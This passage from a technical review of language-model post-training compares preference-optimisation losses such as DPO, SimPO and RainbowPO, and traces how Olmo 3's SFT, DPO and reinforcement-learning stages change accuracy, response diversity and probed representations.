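The recommended settings concentrate training on pairs the model ranks wrongly, whereas Li's settings push the two responses in every pair apart almost equally hard, even when they are already well separated.

This is a plausible reason for SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters, but only a rerun with other settings could confirm it. It also doesn't explain why the same settings did well at 7 billion. Tuned runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B suggest that size alone doesn't make SimPO the best choice. They trained the base version on different mathematics data, and SimPO scored 78.9 on GSM8K, behind DPO's 83.0. Their best β for SimPO was 20, the highest they tried, so a higher value might have done better.

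Some of Li's findings survive these objections. None of the 19 variants, at the settings used, improved the 1.5B model by anything close to 10 points. SimPO with β = 0.1 is a poor choice for that model, and a ranking from one model size can't be assumed to hold at another. The narrow spread on MATH also stands, but all the training used GSM8K problems, so it shows only that differences learned on one benchmark hardly carried over to another. The loss may still matter for a model trained on hard mathematics. Without SimPO, the spread on GSM8K falls from 19.3 points to 8.9.

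### How β affects the size of updates

In the theory behind DPO, a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. In practice β also multiplies the gradient. The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

At the start of training $\Delta = 0$, so this equals $-\beta/2$. Halving β halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would. Two runs with different values of β and the same learning rate therefore differ in both the objective and the speed of training.

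Kruzhilov showed this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a 20-fold range of β. The final KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the lowest values of β the model barely changed.

A simple model explains this pattern. Suppose a pair stops having an effect once its gradient falls below some small value $\tau$, because of noise or because training ends. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the margin at which training stalls:

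$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, this gives:

| β | Margin at which training stalls |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (the gradient is too small from the start) |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.003 | 462 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs, so the position of the peak isn't an independent prediction, but the rise and fall on either side of the peak match the measured margins.

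Choosing β by the lowest loss is a mistake, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 with β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. In one pair of runs, Kruzhilov doubled β and halved the learning rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 14 points.

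AdamW hides much of this effect, as it does with other constant factors in a loss. In Kruzhilov's runs with AdamW, the suppression appeared only at very small β. Most developers will therefore notice it less than the plain gradient descent experiments suggest.

The confounder can be worse in comparisons between losses, because lowering β shrinks DPO's initial gradient but enlarges IPO's, which is $-1/\beta$. At β = 0.1, the initial derivative is 0.05 in size for DPO and 10 for IPO, a 200-fold difference. AdamW can hide most of this difference too.

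Kruzhilov divides DPO's loss by β and subtracts a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the initial gradient $-1/2$ for any β. This lets an experimenter vary β without also varying the initial step size. With the learning rate rescaled to match, eight paired runs showed no significant difference from ordinary DPO in downstream scores.

### Adding components one at a time

When a variant outperforms DPO, only one of its changes may be responsible. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) split ten methods into seven components and added each component to DPO separately. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then averaged the change in both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from each of two AI judges.

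| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.8 | – |
| Mixed reference (part SFT model, part constant margin) | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Weighting pairs by the model's uncertainty | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling of the training responses | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Constant margin, as in SimPO | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared loss, as in IPO | −1.2 | not tested |
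| SFT term, as in ORPO | not tested | −2.3 |

Length normalisation helped most. The mixed reference helped only when combined with length normalisation, while rejection sampling helped only without it. Individual win rates had standard errors of 0.7 to 1.5 points, so these interactions are suggestive at best.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference and uncertainty weighting. Together with a longer warm-up adjustment, these raised the length-controlled win rate under the GPT-4 judge from 41.9 to 51.7. The measured contribution of each part depends on how it is tested. Adding the mixed reference after length normalisation raised the win rate by 3.2 points, but removing it from the finished method lowered it by only 1.1, and under the other judge removing it slightly improved the score. Zhao and colleagues also tuned settings greedily at each step based on AlpacaEval 2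 results, so some of the final gain probably comes from repeated selection on the benchmark.

The poor result for the SFT term agrees with the ORPO experiment above, where removing the term helped an SFT model. On GSM8K, however, ORPO with the SFT term had the highest average among Li's 20 loss functions. Imitating the chosen response may be more useful when that response is a correct solution than when it is merely the one a judge preferred.

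### Robustness to settings

A method that performs best after a huge hyperparameter search may be a poor choice for a team that can do only three training runs, so Ahrabian and colleagues compared the full distribution of each method's results. They trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on safety and helpfulness data, using about 86,000 GPU hours, and used a reward model to score responses to prompts from another dataset.

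At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly, and SimPO won 51% of direct comparisons with DPO. LN-DPO's responses were 16% shorter than DPO's and SimPO's were 23% shorter, and both models stayed closer to the SFT model. The difference in quality was larger between runs at each method's 75th percentile. DPO's quality dropped sharply there, and it won only 44% of comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model.

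How robust a method looks depends on the range of settings tested, though. DPO's values of β ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5. A wider range is likely to include more bad values. The researchers extended the ranges until results levelled off or became very unstable, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. The finding is still useful for a developer who starts from published settings, because SimPO's narrow recommended range mostly worked, whereas DPO's β needed more care.

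### One variant, many verdicts

The published differences between SimPO and DPO show how much depends on the setup:

| Study | Model and test | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, GSM8K | −10.4 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GSM8K, strict parser | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GSM8K, flexible parser | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +0.8 |
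| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2, one epoch | +10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, three epochs and more tuning | +4.8 |

SimPO does better on AlpacaEval 2 than on mathematics. Its lead over DPO there was largest after a single epoch and halved when DPO got more training and tuning. The lead almost disappeared in the study that tuned every method, but that study also used a different model and responses written by other models.

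A developer can find out what SimPO changes for a particular model by training separate copies with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO from the same SFT checkpoint. Comparing DPO with LN-DPO shows the effect of length normalisation, and comparing LN-DPO with SimPO shows the effect of replacing the reference model with a constant margin. As usual, each method needs an equally large search over settings, and every run needs a record of response length and KL divergence.

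## Attributing a change to a training stage

Researchers comparing preference losses usually start every run from the same SFT checkpoint. When developers release the checkpoint from each stage, researchers can also work backwards from the finished model, testing earlier checkpoints to find where a change occurred, such as a drop in factual recall.

### What intermediate checkpoints can rule out

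Suppose a researcher tests a base model and its SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints on the same questions with the same settings. If accuracy drops from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, the cause can't be reinforcement learning, which came later, or a difference in pretraining, because all the checkpoints come from the same base model.

The fall still has several possible causes. If $M_{k-1}$ is the model before stage $k$ and $Y$ is the benchmark score, the measured step is

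$$\Delta_k = Y\big(T_k(M_{k-1};\, d, l, h, s)\big) - Y(M_{k-1}),$$

where $T_k$ stands for training with data $d$, loss $l$, settings $h$ (including the number of steps) and seed $s$. This compares the whole stage with no further training. It doesn't show what would have happened with the same data and another loss, or with more SFT instead. The step also depends on $M_{k-1}$, so the same DPO stage could have a different effect after different SFT.

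Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for the DPO stage of Olmo 3 and picked the best candidates partly by their benchmark scores. Some of the change measured at this stage may therefore come from checkpoint selection rather than from DPO itself.

### Olmo 3 Think after each stage

Olmo 3 is a good case for this kind of analysis because its developers released the data and checkpoints for every stage. These are the scores of the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering:

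| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL, 750 steps | 32B RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
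| IFBench (explicit instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Some stages had similar effects at both model sizes. DPO raised coding scores by 7.3 and 6.1 points, while the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning on the 32B model added 1.6 and the 7B model's reinforcement learning added 0.1. DPO lowered scores on both tests of following explicit instructions, and reinforcement learning then raised them by 8 to 13 points. Repeated evaluations of one model give IFEval scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so testing noise alone is unlikely to explain these changes. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs.

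In the reinforcement learning stage, 30,186 of the 104,869 prompts (29%) contain constraints that a program can check, and IFEval also scores responses by checking such constraints. SFT or DPO on the same prompts, with responses that pass the checks, might have produced part of the gain, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the right method for teaching a model to follow instructions.

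The last two columns of the table give a much cleaner comparison. The last column comes from continuing the 32B model's reinforcement learning on the same dataset, so the main difference between the two is the number of steps. IFBench rose by another 20.5 points and AIME 2025 by 5.6, while AlpacaEval 2 fell by 5.1. Ettinger and colleagues describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, but safety rose by 14.8 points.

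The chosen responses in Olmo's DPO stage came from Qwen3 32B. Further SFT on that model's responses made the Olmo SFT model worse, but DPO improved it by pairing such responses with much weaker ones. Better examples to imitate therefore can't explain the gain, which depended on the contrast between responses and on a loss that can use it.

### Why reinforcement learning gained more after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements when it followed DPO than when it directly followed SFT. Readers can't detect this interaction from a stage-by-stage table.

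Suppose an SFT model scores 50, DPO alone raises it to 54, reinforcement learning alone raises it to 55, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raises it to 62. A stage-by-stage table attributes 4 points to DPO and 8 to reinforcement learning. But removing DPO from the full recipe would lower the score by 7 points, because reinforcement learning adds only 5 points without it. The table includes the whole 3-point interaction in the later stage's gain.

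A developer who judged DPO only by the score right after it could therefore undervalue it. They could also overvalue it, since the larger gain may have come from having an extra training stage of any kind. A control with more SFT in place of DPO would test this, although the failed SFT on Qwen responses suggests that simple imitation would not have been enough.

The finding also doesn't show that DPO has to come before reinforcement learning. Testing that requires a run with the same two stages in the opposite order. Some of the training text would still differ between the runs, because a model generates its own responses during reinforcement learning, and the filters that remove uninformative prompts depend on those responses.

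### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model. They did separate runs with rewards for mathematics, code, precise instruction following or a general mix of tasks. They removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining data, because contamination can make even uninformative rewards appear to work, as the experiments with spurious rewards suggested.

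Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested six of the RL-Zero models. On GSM8K, these models scored between 49.8% and 61.0% with one attempt. The base model scored 56%, Think scored 93%, and Instruct, a version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing out its reasoning, scored 80%. On IFEval, the RL-Zero models scored about 49% and Think scored 79%.

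RL-Zero and Think used different prompts for reinforcement learning, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of SFT and DPO alone. The base model's GSM8K score is also uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues reported 75.5% for the same base model under their own evaluation setup, about 20 points higher with no further training. That difference is larger than the gap between the base model and any RL-Zero model.

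### Instruction data in the base model

The base model is often the starting point for stage-by-stage analysis, but it may already have trained on instruction data. Olmo 3's pretraining has a main stage of 5.9 trillion tokens, a mid-training stage of 100 billion, and a final stage for long documents. These are the 7B model's average scores after each:

| Stage | Mathematics | Code | Science questions, multiple choice | Reading and recall |
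|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 71.3 |
| Long documents | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 72.5 |

Mathematics performance rose by 36.3 points before any instruction tuning. The mid-training data included Tülu 3's SFT examples, reasoning written by other models, and large amounts of synthetic mathematics. For one mathematics dataset, the developers generated 100 new problems in the style of each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems.

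Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction and reasoning data by training on an earlier version of the mixture with and without that data, keeping the number of tokens fixed. Including it raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and improved every other category by 1 to 3 points. The mathematics data probably had a larger effect. A mixture with extra instruction data but no mathematics, code or reasoning examples scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture.

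These choices still mattered after SFT. Between the first and fifth versions of the mixture, the average score rose by 3.4 points for the mid-trained models and by 2.1 points for the same models after SFT. Someone who saw only the SFT models could easily attribute the improvement to the SFT data.

Even the format of the instruction data can change a base model's score. When the developers kept the special markers that separate chat turns, the model began to write them in its answers. The scorer could no longer parse those answers, so the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. The developers left the markers out of mid-training, so the model first trained on them during SFT.

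Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, removed whole categories from a pretraining dataset and trained each version from scratch at a scale of 100 billion tokens:

| Pretraining data | GSM8K | MBPP (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Without web text | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Without instruction, reasoning and mathematics data | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

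The data category that Nguyen and colleagues removed contained general instructions, mathematics datasets and GSM8K's own training problems. Their table therefore supports a claim about the whole category rather than their narrower conclusion that instruction data are crucial. The IFEval score rose slightly without the category, so these data did not improve instruction following by that measure. A run that removed only the general instructions would separate their effect from that of the mathematics data.

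Either way, the effect on attribution is large. In the same project, "base models" with identical architectures and training settings scored between 0.02 and 0.53 on GSM8K after 300 billion tokens, depending on the pretraining dataset.

### Where responses become less varied

Stage-by-stage analysis also works for properties other than accuracy. In *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF helped models generalise to unfamiliar inputs better than SFT did, but made their responses less varied. However, a comparison with an SFT model would not capture any variety already lost during SFT.

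Karouzos and colleagues included the base model. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks and generated 16 responses to every prompt. Their main measure converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then averages the distances between the vectors. The table gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage:

| Models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
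|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety during SFT, while the Instruct model also lost a lot during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues connect this difference to the SFT data, since two related models wrote the responses in Think's data and the responses in Instruct's data came from more sources.

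The comparison has a serious confounder, which they acknowledge. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and it raised variety from 38% at that checkpoint to 62%. SFT therefore doesn't always make responses more uniform, since the same loss reduced variety with one dataset and restored some of it with the next. But this result doesn't show how the Instruct data would have affected the base model. That would require a control that is missing, in which the base model is trained directly on those data.

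The later stages have the same problem. DPO reduced variety by 23 percentage points in Instruct and only 4 in Think, but the preference pairs and the starting models both differed. Applying both preference datasets to both SFT checkpoints would separate their effects with only four DPO runs. Karouzos and colleagues also treat the reinforcement learning stage as the same for Think and Instruct. The algorithm was the same, but Instruct used 171,950 prompts and Think used 104,869, and the mix of subjects differed.

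They tested another possible cause, written reasoning, more directly by making the Think models skip it and answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on the coding test HumanEval, but the answers became hardly more varied. In creative writing, where variety increased most, skipping the reasoning recovered only about 14% of the lost variety. This is good evidence that the reasoning format at test time doesn't cause the uniformity, although the models had not been trained to answer this way.

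A model's answers can become less varied simply because fewer of them are wrong, so the researchers measured variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the loss of variety remained, compared with about 60% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval. The measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solves hard problems less often, so the averages for different models may cover different problems.

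The variety remaining in a model's outputs affects how much it gains from further attempts. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct scored higher with 16 attempts (98.2% to 95.7%).

### What a model represents and what it answers

A model's internal activations can contain the information needed for a correct answer even when the model answers wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tracked this across training stages in six base models and their tuned versions. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the activations, and compared their predictions with the models' answers.

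He measured both with $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to rank cases the wrong way round. A value of 1 means that, given one case of each kind, the model ranks them correctly 76% of the time. The table shows how well three of the models answered questions about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China":

| Model | Base model | After SFT | Final model |
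|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The probes reached 4.54, the highest possible value here, for all three base models, but two of the models answered poorly until SFT. OLMo 3 already answered perfectly, and SFT made it slightly worse. Whether a training stage improves or harms a skill can therefore depend on the base model.

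After tuning, models mostly became worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Across the six model families, $d'$ fell by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The stage responsible varied. On newspaper texts, Olmo 3's $d'$ fell during SFT, from 0.60 for the base model to 0.08 for Think and −0.28 for Instruct. On short chat messages, Instruct's $d'$ fell only during DPO.

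Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into another to find where in the network the change occurred. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's layer 16 activations (of 32 layers) for the words after a negated statement raised the base model to the SFT model's level. Copying the activations for the statement itself at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed both how OLMo 2 encodes the statement and how it turns this information into an answer. These experiments locate a change inside the network, but they can't identify the training examples that caused it.

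For that, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data and added 1,994 judgements about news texts. He varied only the added judgements and used three seeds for each version:

| Added training examples | Newspaper texts | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
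| Authorship, random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question about topic | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Official SFT model, for comparison | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

The runs with correct and random labels used the same texts, loss and number of steps, so the difference in their results is due to the labels. Correct labels greatly improved judgements of newspaper texts and textbook summaries but worsened judgements of chat messages, probably because features typical of AI-written news are more typical of human-written chat than of AI-written chat. A word-frequency classifier trained on the news texts also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

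The experiment shows that a small amount of SFT data can determine the direction of a change. It doesn't explain the decline in the official SFT model, because the run without added judgements didn't reproduce that decline. That run used only about 2% of the official conversations and trained only a small set of added weights, and either difference could explain why the decline didn't appear.

### Adding skills or making existing ones usable

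These results are relevant to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which implies that instruction tuning mostly makes existing skills easier to use. Researchers can test this by checking whether an earlier checkpoint already has a given skill in some form.

One way to tell whether a training stage added an ability or made an existing one more reliable is to allow more attempts. All the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. With one attempt, the base model solved 56% and the Think model solved 93%. Since the answers are numbers, lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of the success with 16 attempts. For these problems, instruction tuning seems to have mainly made the model more reliable.

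But a model with only a weak skill can still solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Raising the chance per attempt from 10% to 95% could reasonably count as teaching the skill. GSM8K is also fairly easy, so this result is weak evidence about the contest problems on which the Think models improved after SFT. In the earlier retest of s1.1-7B, the model's lead over its starting model grew with more attempts, which suggests that SFT can sometimes extend the range of problems a model solves.

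Probes can also be used to look for an existing skill, but their results can be misleadingly positive. In Laubrock's authorship task, a classifier that used only word frequencies did better on the chat messages than the typical probe, with a $d'$ of 1.73 against 1.35. The information was in the text, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise AI writing. Probing negated statements gives stronger evidence, because judging them requires knowing geography and understanding "not".

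A skill that a base model clearly has may still come from instruction data. If a developer moves 100,000 worked solutions from SFT to mid-training, the base model will probably become better at mathematics and SFT will appear to add less, though the finished model might be much the same. A skill learned from the same examples can therefore be credited to either pretraining or instruction tuning, depending on when the developer used them.

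The most informative experiment would remove one type of data from every stage, including pretraining, and then restore it in one stage at a time. Each version would go through the same later stages, and researchers would test every checkpoint with a suitable prompt, allowing one attempt and then many. If the skill associated with that data appears only when SFT includes the data, and no prompt or number of attempts reveals it in the previous checkpoint, SFT has probably added it. If the previous checkpoint often succeeds with a better prompt, SFT has mostly made an existing skill easier to use.
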